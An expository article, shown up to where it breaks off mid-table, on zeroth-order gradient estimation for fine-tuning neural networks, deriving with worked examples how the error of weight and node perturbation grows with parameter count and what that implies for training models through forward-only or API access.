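# Estimating gradients by perturbation in black-box fine-tuning: how variance grows with parameter count and what that limits

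## What a gradient is and what a black box withholds

Zeroth-order training improves a machine-learning model by adding random noise to some of the numbers that govern its behaviour, measuring how its score changes, and moving those numbers in the directions that improved the score. It needs only values of the score, whereas backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, also needs derivatives, which it has to compute using the model's internals.

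Most researchers long thought that random perturbation was far too noisy for fine-tuning models with billions of parameters. Then Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, used it to adapt language models of up to 66 billion parameters. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used a related method that scores a population of randomly altered copies of a model. How far these results contradict the earlier belief depends on exactly what it was, which requires some background to explain.

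### Slopes, and how to measure one

A neural network is a long formula containing adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Here d is the number of parameters the trainer perturbs, which may be all of them. Training requires a loss, a single number that measures how badly the model does on a batch of examples. A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the usual loss is high when the model gave little probability to the actual next token.

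The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter. Each slope is the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases and the others stay fixed. The loss falls fastest in the direction opposite to the gradient, so gradient descent multiplies each slope by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the corresponding parameter. It then measures the slopes again at the new position. Training takes more steps than necessary if the learning rate is too small, but a rate that is too large overshoots because each slope is accurate only near the point where it was measured.

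An example with two parameters shows all of this in numbers. Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015), in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning*, work with the function

f(x₁, x₂) = ln x₁ + x₁x₂ − sin x₂

at the point x₁ = 2, x₂ = 5. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are the parameters of a tiny model and f is its loss. Someone who can evaluate f but knows no calculus can still find the slopes: nudge one parameter by a small step h, see how much f changes, and divide by h. This is a finite difference. With h = 0.01:

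| Parameters | Loss | Change | Change ÷ 0.01 | Exact slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 5) | 11.65207 | – | – | – |
| (2.01, 5) | 11.70706 | 0.05499 | 5.499 | 5.5 |
| (2, 5.01) | 11.66919 | 0.01712 | 1.712 | 1.716 |

The small errors come from the curve bending between the two points. Stepping 0.01 in both directions and dividing the difference by 0.02 cancels most of that error and gives 5.500004 for the first slope. Shrinking h also helps, but below some step size the estimate gets worse again because, as Baydin and colleagues explain, a computer keeps a limited number of digits, and subtracting two nearly equal losses leaves few of them.

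One step of gradient descent using both slopes, with a learning rate of 0.01, moves the parameters to about (1.945, 4.983) and lowers the loss from 11.65 to 11.32.

Now suppose the experimenter nudges both parameters at once, each by 0.01. The loss rises by 0.0722, which is approximately the sum of the two separate effects, but the experimenter can't tell from this total how much of the rise came from x₁. Slopes of 5.5 and 1.72 would produce it, and so would slopes of 0 and 7.22. One measurement gives the slope along one direction, and a gradient in two dimensions needs two measurements. Zeroth-order methods for large models nudge many values at once, so they all have this ambiguity.

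### What backpropagation computes, and from what

Nudging parameters one at a time removes the ambiguity but takes an extra run of the model for each parameter. *Numerical Gradient*, a page of the interactive tutorial MicroGPT Visualized, does this for a toy language model with 2,480 parameters. It raises one parameter by 0.00001, runs the whole model again, records the slope, restores the parameter, and moves on to the next. Each training step therefore takes 2,480 runs on top of the first. For a model with 13 billion parameters, at a thousand runs a second, one step would take about 150 days. When Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned a model of that size with backpropagation for comparison, they used 625 steps, which would take more than 250 years at 150 days each.

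Backpropagation computes every slope with one forward run and one backward sweep. The forward run computes the loss and records the intermediate results. The backward sweep starts at the loss and works towards the parameters, calculating how strongly each operation's output depends on its inputs and multiplying these sensitivities together. In the example, x₂ affects the loss by two routes. The product x₁x₂ contributes a slope of x₁, which is 2, and the term −sin x₂ contributes −cos x₂, which is −0.284 at x₂ = 5. They add up to 1.716, the exact slope in the table. The same sweep gives 5.5 for x₁.

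Baydin and colleagues report that the general form of backpropagation computes the whole gradient with a constant multiple of the computation needed to run the function, always under six and typically two to three, however many parameters there are. In their timings on a formula from physical chemistry with 50 variables, this method took 1.96 times as long as one evaluation of the formula, and finite differences took 28.6 times as long.

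The calculation for x₂ required knowing that one operation was a product and another a sine, as well as the inputs to each. Someone who sees only the final 11.652 knows neither the operations nor their inputs. In a real network, the equivalent information is the architecture, the weights and the activations, which are the outputs of the network's internal units for a given example.

Malladi and colleagues found that training a model took up to twelve times as much memory as running it, counting the stored activations, the gradients and the running averages kept by Adam, a popular refinement of gradient descent. A graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory could run a model with 30 billion parameters but train one with only 2.7 billion.

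### Fine-tuning, and scores that have no slope

Few people train a large model from scratch. Instead, they fine-tune one that a laboratory has already trained on a vast body of text, which means training it further on a narrower task. *A Survey for LLM Tuning Methods*, by Nakajima, Kim and colleagues, defines fine-tuning as updating the parameters with gradients from the task, which describes the usual practice. Zeroth-order fine-tuning updates the same parameters but estimates the gradient from scores.

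Some of those scores are rewards, for which higher is better, and reversing a reward's sign turns it into a loss. Qiu and colleagues use a puzzle called Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. A short program checks the finished answer and gives one reward for the whole response, without indicating which tokens earned it.

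Backpropagation can't differentiate such a checker. A tiny change in the weights usually leaves the answer unchanged, so the slope of the reward is zero almost everywhere and undefined where the answer flips. The standard remedy is reinforcement learning, which samples several answers, scores them, and adjusts the weights to make the better ones more probable. That last step still uses backpropagation, which works because the probabilities do have slopes. A zeroth-order method can use the reward directly. It changes the weights enough to flip some answers in a batch and counts how many are correct. Malladi and colleagues trained on accuracy this way.

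### Two situations under one name

The phrase "black box" means different things in work on access to AI models and in work on optimization. In work on access, it describes what an outsider may see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines black-box access as designing inputs, sending them to a system and analysing what comes back. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the system's inner workings, and white-box access is full access, including to weights, gradients and fine-tuning. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses the same three levels.

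In optimization, "black-box" describes an algorithm that uses only function values. Sun, Shao and colleagues (2022), in *Black-Box Tuning for Language-Model-as-a-Service*, treat "black-box", "zeroth-order" and "gradient-free" as synonyms. In this sense, a black-box method can still change every weight in the model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), for instance, classes evolution strategies as black-box optimization and applies them to all of a model's parameters. *On the Evolution of Federated Post-Training Large Language Models* (2025) surveys training shared among parties who keep their data private. Its table of "black-box tuning" includes both methods that alter a full local copy of the model and methods that only adjust a prompt sent to an API, the interface through which a company's customers call its model.

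These are different predicaments, and each needs its own name.

Forward-only access means that the trainer can change the weights and run the model but cannot differentiate through it. This restriction often has causes other than secrecy. Malladi and colleagues worked with openly published models, and the obstacle they addressed was memory. In other cases, part of the system has no derivative. *Position* (Liu, Lang and colleagues, 2026) mentions simulators and external tools connected to neural networks. The network may also be a physical device, such as an optical circuit, whose behaviour no one can write down exactly enough to differentiate.

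With output-only access, a user can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see or change the weights. Sun and colleagues say that model owners withhold the weights because of commercial considerations and the risk of misuse. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) describes the result as a "fine-tuning bottleneck": full updates are impossible without the weights, and even methods that train only a few added parameters need the model's internal computations for backpropagation.

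The line between black-box and white-box access is not entirely sharp. Sun and colleagues assumed an API that accepts arbitrary vectors in place of words, so Nakajima and colleagues class Sun's method as grey-box. Some companies also sell fine-tuning as a service, but there the company computes the gradients and the customer only supplies examples.

### The argument in four premises

The pessimistic case about training through an API usually appears in pieces. Put together, it runs like this:

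1. Each query, meaning one evaluation of the model or of the score it earns, returns one number or a few.
2. The error of an estimated gradient grows with the number of values perturbed.
3. Training slows in proportion to that error.
4. Training a model through an API requires perturbing as many values as the model has parameters.

If all four premises hold, nobody can train a large model through output-only access. The fourth puts the number of perturbed values in the billions, the second and third imply that training with that many would take impossibly long, and the first rules out avoiding the problem by getting more information from each answer.

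The first premise looks the safest. A loss is a single number by definition, and commercial APIs provide little more information. *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* (2025) reports that providers typically reveal log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. Backpropagation on the same batch would give billions of partial derivatives.

Liu and colleagues restate the standard result that the variance of the usual random estimates, a measure of their scatter, grows in proportion to d. *An Educated Guess* (2026) gives the intuition that in a space with very many dimensions, a direction picked at random is usually a bad guess at the gradient.

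Theory also supports the third premise, though more conditionally. Malladi and colleagues note that classical lower bounds suggest convergence slows linearly with model size, and *Training of Physical Neural Networks* (2024) gives the same linear scaling as the reason gradient-free training of hardware is typically slow. Qiu and colleagues cite a 2019 analysis by Vemula and co-workers in which the penalty is quadratic in the number of parameters. These bounds describe the worst case within a class of functions, and much of the dispute since 2023 is about whether the loss of an already trained language model behaves like that worst case.

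The fourth premise amounts to a claim that changing the input is no substitute for changing the weights. Unlike the other premises, it does not concern noise or estimation. It needs defending because an API user cannot perturb the weights, only the input, which contains far fewer numbers. Whether the premise is true depends partly on what counts as training.

An experiment with forward-only access can test the second and third premises but not the fourth, however large the model is. Success at tuning prompts through an API supports the fourth but leaves the second and third untested. Liu and colleagues make this point about work before 2023, most of which searched for adversarial inputs (inputs altered to make a model err) or better prompts, in spaces so small that variance and the number of queries needed caused little trouble. They also reject the view that zeroth-order methods are "fundamentally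 limited", and blame the usual way of building them, which is to add independent noise to every parameter.

The answer matters to developers who build on a proprietary model because it determines whether they could adapt the model through queries alone as thoroughly as fine-tuning would. It also matters to companies that withhold weights partly to prevent misuse, and to the auditors and regulators who judge those companies' safeguards, because they need to know whether withholding the weights also keeps outsiders from retraining the model.

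## Weight perturbation and the size of its error

Weight perturbation estimates a gradient by adding random noise to all of a model's parameters at once and measuring how much the loss changes. An exact formula for the estimate's expected error confirms the second premise of the pessimistic case, that the error grows with the number of parameters perturbed.

### The procedure

Let θ be the list of d parameters and L(θ) the loss. The one-sided version of the method goes like this:

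1. Measure the loss L(θ) with the parameters as they are.
2. Draw a random direction z, which is a list of d independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The simplest choice is a coin flip, +1 or −1, for each parameter.
3. Add σz to the parameters, where σ is a small number called the perturbation scale, and measure the loss again.
4. Divide the change in loss by σ. This gives the slope of the loss along z.
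5. Multiply that single number by z. The result is a list of d estimated slopes.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for N random directions and average the results.

In symbols, with ĝ for the estimated gradient:

ĝ = (1/N) Σᵢ [L(θ + σzᵢ) − L(θ)]/σ · zᵢ

The two-sided version measures the loss at θ + σz and at θ − σz and divides the difference by 2σ. For N directions, it takes 2N evaluations, while the one-sided version takes N + 1. *An Educated Guess* uses one-sided estimates because the same number of evaluations covers about twice as many directions.

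A model with three parameters shows how weight perturbation estimates a gradient. Suppose that its loss is 10, that its slopes, which the experimenter does not know, are 3, −2 and 1, and that the loss is linear in the parameters, so a finite step causes no error. With σ = 0.1 and coin flips z = (+1, −1, +1), the loss rises by 0.1 × (3 + 2 + 1) = 0.6, from 10 to 10.6. The slope along z is therefore 0.6 / 0.1 = 6, and multiplying it by each coin flip gives an estimated gradient of (6, −6, 6). All three signs are correct, but every entry is too large in magnitude.

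There are eight possible sets of coin flips. Reversing all three signs leaves the estimate unchanged, because the measured slope and the direction both change sign, so only four cases differ:

| Coin flips | New loss | Slope along z | Estimated gradient | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +, +, + | 10.2 | 2 | (2, 2, 2) | 18 |
| +, +, − | 10.0 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 14 |
| +, −, + | 10.6 | 6 | (6, −6, 6) | 50 |
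| +, −, − | 10.4 | 4 | (4, −4, −4) | 30 |
| Average | | | (3, −2, 1) | 28 |

The squared error is the sum of the squared differences between the estimated and true slopes. None of the four estimates is close to the true gradient, and one trial was wasted because the effects cancelled, but the average of the four is exactly the true gradient.

Step 1 matters because if we didn't subtract the starting loss, the flips +, −, + would give 10.6/0.1 = 106 instead of 6, and the reversed flips would give 94. The resulting estimates, (106, −106, 106) and (−94, 94, −94), would still average to (6, −6, 6), but each would be far off.

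### Origins

Jabri and Flower (1992), in *Weight Perturbation*, gave the method its name, although they perturbed one weight at a time. They wanted neural networks to learn on analog chips, where backpropagation needs extra circuits to compute derivatives and carry signals backwards. Measuring a slope by perturbation needs only the circuits that already run the network. In a simulation, they trained a small network to classify electrical recordings from inside the heart. It got 91% of 2,600 test cases right, the same as with backpropagation.

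Several methods from 1992 avoid the extra run per weight by perturbing all the weights at once. Spall (1992), in *Multivariate stochastic approximation using a simultaneous perturbation gradient approximation*, presented this as a general way to optimize a system from noisy measurements. His method, usually called SPSA, takes two measurements per update regardless of the number of parameters. Cauwenberghs, in *A Fast Stochastic Error-Descent Algorithm for Supervised Learning and Optimization*, and Alspector, Meir and colleagues, in *A Parallel Gradient Descent Method for Learning in Analog VLSI Neural Networks*, independently developed nearly the same rule for neural networks, again with analog hardware in mind. Both built on a 1990 scheme by Dembo and Kailath that also perturbed all the weights together but did not subtract the starting loss. Cauwenberghs attributes much of his method's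 gain in speed to subtracting it.

Malladi and colleagues applied the two-sided version to language models, using Gaussian noise and, by default, one direction per update.

### The forward gradient

All these methods find the slope along z by taking a small step. *Gradients without Backpropagation* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2022) computes it exactly. At every operation in the model, its "forward gradient" method computes both the usual value and the rate at which that value changes as the parameters move along z.

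An example is the function from the previous section, f = ln x₁ + x₁x₂ − sin x₂, at the point (2, 5). When both parameters increase at the same rate, ln x₁ changes at a rate of 0.5, the product at 5 + 2 = 7 and the sine at 0.284, so the slope of f is 0.5 + 7 − 0.284 = 7.216. Raising both parameters by 0.01 increased f by 0.0722, which agrees with this slope.

The forward gradient follows every operation, so it needs the same internals as backpropagation, which neither forward-only nor output-only access provides. It suits people who have the internals but lack the memory to store every activation. Baydin and colleagues put its typical running time at one to three times that of an ordinary run. Malladi and colleagues calculate that it takes slightly more than twice the memory of running the model, because the computer has to hold z as well as the weights, whereas a method based on small steps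 can regenerate z from a random seed instead of storing it. The forward gradient also cannot use a score that has no slope, such as a count of correct answers.

Computing the slope along z exactly doesn't make the gradient estimate exact, because most of the error comes from multiplying that one number by a random direction. Ren, Kornblith and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Forward Gradient with Local Losses*, found the variance of the basic forward gradient too high to train large networks effectively.

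### Right on average, and how far off

Write g for the true gradient, gⱼ for the slope of parameter j and zⱼ for the noise that parameter received. If the steps are small, the slope along z is the sum of every gₖzₖ. Multiplying that sum by zⱼ gives the estimate for parameter j:

ĝⱼ = gⱼzⱼ² + Σₖ≠ⱼ gₖzₖzⱼ

Baydin and colleagues prove from this that the estimate is correct on average. The average of zⱼ² is 1, because the noise has mean 0 and variance 1. The average of zₖzⱼ is 0, because the two numbers are independent and each averages 0. The average of the estimate is therefore gⱼ.

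In a single draw, however, the second part need not be zero. With coin flips, zⱼ² is always 1, so the estimate is the right slope plus or minus the slope of every other parameter. In the example with flips +, −, +, the first parameter's true slope was 3, but its estimate was 6 because the other two parameters contributed 2 and 1. In a model with 7 billion parameters, each parameter's estimate also includes the slopes of the other 6,999,999,999.

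The size of the error follows by counting. The slopes of the other parameters add, on average, the sum of their squares to the squared error of ĝⱼ. The parameter's own term adds (μ4 − 1)gⱼ², where μ4 is the fourth moment of the noise, meaning the average of z⁴. The products between different terms average to zero. Summed over all d estimates, each squared slope therefore appears d − 1 times as contamination of other parameters' estimates and μ4 − 1 times as an error in its own. Averaging N independent directions divides the total by N. With ‖g‖² for the sum of all the squared slopes, the expected squared error is

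E‖ĝ − g‖² = (d + μ4 − 2)/N · ‖g‖²

*An Educated Guess* gives this formula. For the three-parameter example, d is 3, μ4 is 1 for coin flips and ‖g‖² is 9 + 4 + 1 = 14, so the formula predicts 2 × 14 = 28, as in the table.

The formula has no term for the model's architecture or its data. It also gives the same result whether a few parameters have nearly all the slope or all of them share it equally, because it uses only the sum of squares. So for independent noise in every parameter, no property of pretrained language models can reduce the relative error. Any explanation of why the method works on them has to concern how training can work with such an inaccurate estimate.

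Perturbing one randomly chosen parameter gives no smaller an error than perturbing all of them at once. *Memory-Efficient Gradient Unrolling for Large-Scale Bi-level Optimization* (2024) lists this as another valid choice of z, in which the chosen parameter gets noise of size √d and the rest stay unchanged. This estimate is also right on average, and its expected squared error is (d − 1)‖g‖², the same as for coin flips. The error is large because each measurement gives only one number about d unknown slopes.

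The two methods differ only when measurements accumulate. Perturbing the parameters one at a time gives the whole gradient after d measurements, apart from the error of the finite step. After d independent random directions, the squared error is still about as large as ‖g‖², because random directions partly overlap. Alspector and colleagues concluded that if learning needs a precise gradient throughout, random perturbation seems to have no advantage over perturbing one weight at a time. It has an advantage only if a rough estimate is good enough, which they thought likely early in training.

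Using more examples for each measurement doesn't solve the problem either. Ren and colleagues worked out the variance when a whole batch of examples shares one Gaussian perturbation. One part comes from the random choice of examples and shrinks as the batch grows. The other part, (d + 1)‖g‖², doesn't depend on batch size.

### Why the type of noise barely matters

The noise distribution affects the formula only through μ4, which *An Educated Guess* gives as 1 for coin flips, 9/5 for uniform noise and 3 for Gaussian noise. Coin flips are the best choice because μ4 can't be lower than 1 for noise of variance 1. The choice matters with three parameters, where the expected squared error is 28 with coin flips, 39.2 with uniform noise and 56 with Gaussian noise. With 7 billion parameters, switching from Gaussian noise to coin flips reduces the error by less than one part in 3 billion.

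Spall's *An Overview of the Simultaneous Perturbation Method for Efficient Optimization* (1998) recommends coin flips and cites a proof by Sadegh and Spall that they are optimal. *Can Forward Gradient Match Backpropagation?* (2023) reports that Belouze reached the same conclusion for the forward gradient in 2022. Both results are consistent with the formula, but the advantage of coin flips is negligible in a large model.

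Spall had a stronger reason to avoid Gaussian noise. His version divides the change in loss by each parameter's noise, while the procedure above multiplies by it. For coin flips the two are the same, since dividing by 1 or −1 gives the same result as multiplying by it. But a Gaussian number is sometimes very close to zero, and dividing by it gives an enormous estimate. Malladi and colleagues multiply, so they can use Gaussian noise safely.

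### From squared error to alignment

A gradient estimate with a large error can still point in the right direction. If it is only too long, say by a factor of ten, a smaller learning rate corrects it. Alignment, the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true gradients, is therefore more informative than the size of the error. It is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

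The error formula gives the alignment almost directly. The estimate consists of the true gradient, of length ‖g‖, plus an error of length about √(d/N)·‖g‖. In many dimensions the error is nearly at right angles to the gradient, so by Pythagoras the squared length of the estimate is about (1 + d/N)‖g‖². Dividing the length of the true gradient by the length of the estimate gives

alignment ≈ √(N/(d + N))

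Kang, Richards and Sabatini (2026), in *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation*, derive almost the same expression for Gaussian noise, with d + N + 1 in place of d + N. They perturbed the activity of a network's units rather than its weights, but the algebra is the same. When N is much smaller than d, the alignment is close to √(N/d). Wang, Markou and Campbell (2025), in *Towards Scalable Backpropagation-Free Gradient Estimation*, state that with a single direction, alignment falls as one over the square root of the number of parameters.

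| Parameters perturbed (d) | N = 1 | N = 30 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| 1 million | 0.0010 | 0.0055 | 0.032 |
| 7 billion | 0.000012 | 0.000065 | 0.00038 |

For a model with 7 billion parameters, even an estimate from a thousand directions is within about 0.02 degrees of perpendicular to the gradient. Raising the alignment to 0.1 would take about 71 million directions per update.

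The estimate from one direction in such a model is also about 84,000 times as long as the true gradient. Its component along the gradient has the right length on average, but nearly all of the estimate is perpendicular to the gradient. A learning rate that suits the true gradient would therefore move the parameters much too far. How much smaller the learning rate must be, and how much that slows training, depends on how the loss curves in those perpendicular directions.

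Yet none of the alignments in the table is negative. The estimate from a single direction z is z multiplied by the slope along z, so its dot product with the true gradient is the square of that slope. The square is at least zero, and averaging over several directions cannot make the result negative. Cauwenberghs proved that no update therefore raises the loss, whichever directions are drawn, if the perturbation and learning rate are small enough and the measurements are accurate.

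Alspector and colleagues measured the angles directly in a network that learned to tell whether an odd or even number of its ten inputs were on. They compared backpropagation's gradient with estimates from 1 to 400 perturbations of size 0.005. The alignment rose with the number of perturbations and was almost always positive, and the few exceptions occurred when there were few perturbations. They remark that "the angles are large but that learning still takes place".

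They and Cauwenberghs disagreed about whether to average several directions per update. He argued that averaging wastes evaluations that would be better used for further updates, but in their simulations learning slowed dramatically when they averaged fewer than a critical number of directions.

### Finite steps and noisy scores

So far the only error has come from the random direction. Real measurements also have error because the step has a finite size and because the score may vary for reasons unrelated to the perturbation.

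Curvature causes the finite-step error here just as it did for single parameters. For f at (2, 5), moving along the direction that raises both parameters equally, the exact slope is 7.2163. Measured with a large step and a smaller one, it comes out as follows:

| σ | One-sided slope | Error | Two-sided slope | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7260 | 0.5096 | 7.3106 | 0.0943 |
| 0.1 | 7.2568 | 0.0405 | 7.2172 | 0.0009 |

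Making the step ten times smaller cuts the one-sided error about thirteenfold and the two-sided error about a hundredfold. In the two-sided version, the quadratic term changes the loss equally at both points, so it cancels in the difference. The remaining error is a bias that Spall gives as proportional to σ², and averaging over more directions does not remove it. In the one-sided version, the quadratic term averages out over many random directions if z and −z are equally likely, but it increases the variance of each estimate.

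The measured score can also vary when the parameters don't. Rounding has this effect, and so does sampling: a language model that picks its words at random may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Suppose this observation noise has variance s² in each evaluation and is independent between evaluations. The difference between two evaluations then has noise of variance 2s². Dividing the difference by 2σ divides the variance by 4σ², leaving s²/(2σ²) in the measured slope. The procedure then multiplies this slope by z, whose squared length averages d. For one two-sided direction, noise therefore adds

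d·s²/(2σ²)

to the expected squared error, and with N directions it adds one Nth of that.

This term and the error from the random direction both grow in proportion to the number of parameters, so that number cancels in their ratio. In a large model, the ratio of this term to the random-direction error is about s²/(2σ²‖g‖²), where σ‖g‖ is the typical change in loss from one perturbation. Observation noise therefore adds relatively little error if it is well below that change, regardless of the number of parameters.

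If a model answers correctly half the time, a score equal to the fraction correct among 100 sampled answers has a standard deviation of 0.05 from chance alone. If a typical perturbation changes the true success rate by 0.01, the ratio is 0.0025/0.0002 = 12.5, so noise contributes 12.5 times as much error as the random choice of direction. Reaching a given alignment then takes 13.5 times as many directions as with a noiseless score. Making σ five times larger would cut the ratio to 0.5, provided the success rate still changed in proportion to the step.

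Experimenters can avoid some of this noise by measuring both losses of a pair on the same batch of examples, as Malladi and colleagues do. A hard batch then raises both losses, and most of the effect cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The noise does not cancel if the measurement itself changes between evaluations. *Zeroth-Order Gradient Estimators under Decision-Dependent Noise* (2025) studies this case, where the noise at θ + σz and the noise at θ − σz are drawn separately from distributions that depend on the parameters.

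With the same σ and number of evaluations, the one-sided version tries twice as many random directions as the two-sided version, so its error from those directions is about half as large. However, its noise term is about twice as large, so it is the better choice only when scores are precise.

Spall claims that one random change to all the variables provides as much information "for optimization" as changing each of them in turn. This seems to contradict everything above, but the noise term also accounts for it. His example is a neural network with 412 weights that controls a wastewater plant. Perturbing the weights one at a time took 824 evaluations per update, and perturbing them together took 2. After 80 updates the two methods had reached similar accuracy, the first with 65,920 evaluations and the second with 160.

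Spall's theory describes the late stage of optimization, near the optimum, where the slopes are close to zero. The error from random directions is proportional to ‖g‖², so it nearly vanishes there and observation noise dominates. Measuring each of the d slopes separately gives each one a noise variance of s²/(2σ²), for a total of d·s²/(2σ²). A single simultaneous perturbation has the same total noise variance but takes 2 evaluations instead of 2d. Far from the optimum, when measurements are precise, the error from random directions dominates, and measuring each slope separately gives a much better gradient estimate.

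The best σ balances the error from noise against the error from the finite step, since the error from random directions does not depend on σ. In the two-sided version, the squared error from noise is proportional to s²/σ² and the squared error from the step is proportional to σ⁴. Their sum is smallest when σ is proportional to the cube root of s, so the best σ doubles if the noise becomes eight times larger. Fine adjustment of σ gains little while both errors are small compared with the error from random directions. This was the case in the network of Alspector and colleagues, who traced the large angles almost entirely to perturbing the weights together rather than to the step size.

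In a large model, even a small σ can move the parameters a long way. The distance is about σ√d, so the σ of 0.001 that Cauwenberghs used in his simulations would move the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter model a distance of about 84. The loss may or may not stay close to linear over that distance.

The perturbation also cannot be too small. Alspector and colleagues point out that on a chip it must be large enough to have a measurable effect on the output. A similar limit applies even without noise when the reward counts correct answers, because σ must be large enough to change some of the answers.

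## Node perturbation: adding noise to units instead of weights

Weight perturbation is inaccurate because each measurement gives one number about d unknown slopes. In a neural network, however, those slopes are closely related, because all the weights leading into a unit affect the loss only through that unit's output. The slope for the output and the inputs the unit received are enough to calculate the slopes for all of its weights.

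Node perturbation adds random noise to the outputs of units, estimates how the loss depends on each output, and uses those estimates and the units' inputs to calculate the weight changes. A layer usually has far fewer outputs than weights, so this requires fewer estimates than adding noise to the weights.

### One layer, step by step

Take a layer with q inputs and k outputs, and therefore kq weights. Output i is the weighted sum hᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼaⱼ, where aⱼ is input j and Wᵢⱼ is the weight connecting the two. Raising Wᵢⱼ by a small amount raises hᵢ by aⱼ times that amount, so the slope for the weight is the slope for hᵢ multiplied by aⱼ. For one training example, node perturbation goes like this:

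1. Run the network, and record the loss and the layer's inputs.
2. Draw φ, a list of k independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1.
3. Run the network again with σφ added to the layer's outputs, and measure the loss.
4. Divide the change in loss by σ and multiply the result by φ. This gives k estimated output slopes.
5. Multiply each output slope by each input to get kq estimated weight slopes.

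In symbols, the estimate for one weight is

Ĝᵢⱼ = [L(h + σφ) − L(h)]/σ · φᵢ · aⱼ

Suppose a layer has inputs 2, 1 and −1 and two outputs, and the loss has unknown slopes of 3 and −2 with respect to those outputs. The true weight slopes are then (6, 3, −3) for the first output and (−4, −2, 2) for the second. With σ = 0.1 and coin flips +, −, the loss rises by 0.1 × (3 + 2) = 0.5. The measured slope is 5, so the estimated output slopes are 5 and −5, and the estimated weight slopes are (10, 5, −5) and (−10, −5, 5). With flips +, + the measured slope is 1, and the estimated weight slopes are (2, 1, −1) for both outputs. The two estimates average to the true slopes, and each has a squared error of 78. Weight perturbation would have an expected squared error of 390 on the same layer, because it has to estimate six slopes instead of two.

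Steps 2 to 4 are weight perturbation with the k outputs in place of the parameters, so the same error formula applies with k in place of d. Step 5 uses the exact inputs. It scales the true slopes and their errors alike, which leaves the relative error unchanged. For N perturbations, the expected squared error is therefore

(k + μ4 − 2)/N · ‖g‖²

where ‖g‖² is now the sum of the squared weight slopes. Yamada and Fujiwara (2026), in *Scalable Perturbation Learning for Online Self-Supervised Learning in Echo State Networks*, give the same result for a single perturbation, alongside the corresponding formula for weight perturbation, which has kq where this one has k.

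For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, and coin-flip noise, the two methods compare as follows:

| | Weight perturbation | Node perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers per perturbation | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Expected squared error, N = 1 | 999,999 ‖g‖² | 999 ‖g‖² |
| Alignment, N = 1 | 0.001 | 0.032 |
| Perturbations for an alignment of 0.95 | about 9.3 million | about 9,300 |

The thousandfold saving comes from knowing that the layer computes weighted sums of its inputs. Weight perturbation makes no such assumption and works on any system with adjustable parameters. Node perturbation also has to keep the layer's inputs in memory until it has measured the change in loss. Ren and colleagues call this memory use its only drawback compared with weight perturbation, but stored activations are also one reason backpropagation needs so much memory.

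### How much faster a network learns

In 2003, Werfel, Xie and Seung, in *Learning curves for stochastic gradient descent in linear feedforward networks*, calculated what the smaller error is worth in training time. Their network was a single linear layer that learned to imitate another layer with fixed weights, from a new random input at every step. Each method has a largest usable learning rate, above which the average error grows. At the best learning rate, the error shrinks by a constant fraction per example:

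| Method | Largest learning rate | Fraction of error removed per example (large layers) | Examples to cut the error to 37%, with k = q = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient | 2/(q + 2) | 1/q | 1,000 |
| Node perturbation | 2/((k + 2)(q + 2)) | 1/(kq) | 1 million |
| Weight perturbation | 2/((kq + 2)(q + 2)) | 1/(kq²) | 1 billion |

For a layer with q inputs and k outputs, learning with the exact gradient takes about q examples, because each random input gives the slopes in only one direction of input space. Perturbation methods are slower by a factor equal to the number of random values in each perturbation, which is k for node perturbation and kq for weight perturbation. Cauwenberghs argued that the largest learning rate falls only with the square root of the number of random values. Werfel and colleagues found that it falls in inverse proportion to the number itself, and simulations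 of a layer with 20 inputs and 25 outputs matched their formulas.

These are the speeds at each method's best learning rate. When Werfel and colleagues gave all three methods the same, very small learning rate, the learning curves were identical apart from a small final error that depends on σ. This is because the parts of an update at right angles to the gradient hardly change the error if the update is small enough. In a two-layer nonlinear network with ten units in each layer, all three methods learned equally well at a learning rate of 0.0004. At 0.004, weight perturbation no longer reached a low error, and at 0.04, node perturbation failed too.

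Werfel and colleagues call their setting "a worst case of sorts" because every input direction matters equally. Oripov, Dienstfrey and colleagues (2025) tested a more realistic one in *Scaling of hardware-compatible perturbative training algorithms*. They simulated networks that classify pictures of clothing. Each network had six convolutional layers, which apply one small set of weights at every position in an image, and three ordinary layers. They varied the number of parameters more than a thousandfold, to over a million, by changing the width of the layers.

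They first counted how many perturbations it took to reach an alignment of 0.95 with the true gradient. The count grew in proportion to the number of parameters for weight perturbation, and in proportion to the square root of that number for node perturbation. One would expect the square root when every layer is widened equally, because doubling the units in two neighbouring layers quadruples the weights between them.

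By contrast, the number of perturbations needed to train a network to classify 80% of test pictures correctly varied less than tenfold across the whole range of sizes, for both methods. Node perturbation reached 80% accuracy only about twice as fast as weight perturbation for most network sizes, although it reached 50% ten times as fast. In a network with 255,000 parameters, both methods eventually matched backpropagation's accuracy of 91.6%. Reducing the number of clothing categories made training much faster but did not change the time needed to estimate the gradient.

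This is limited evidence against the third premise of the pessimistic case, that training slows in proportion to the error of the gradient, because 80% is an easy target on this task. Oripov and colleagues point out that training only the output layer of a very wide network can give high accuracy, so the larger networks may have needed less training in their other layers.

### One score for many examples

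Besides the case where a whole batch of examples shares one perturbation, Ren and colleagues calculated the variance when each example gets its own. With B for the batch size, V for the variance of the gradient between examples and S for the squared gradient (both averaged over the weights), their results for Gaussian noise are:

| | One perturbation for the whole batch | A separate perturbation for each example |
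|---|---|---|
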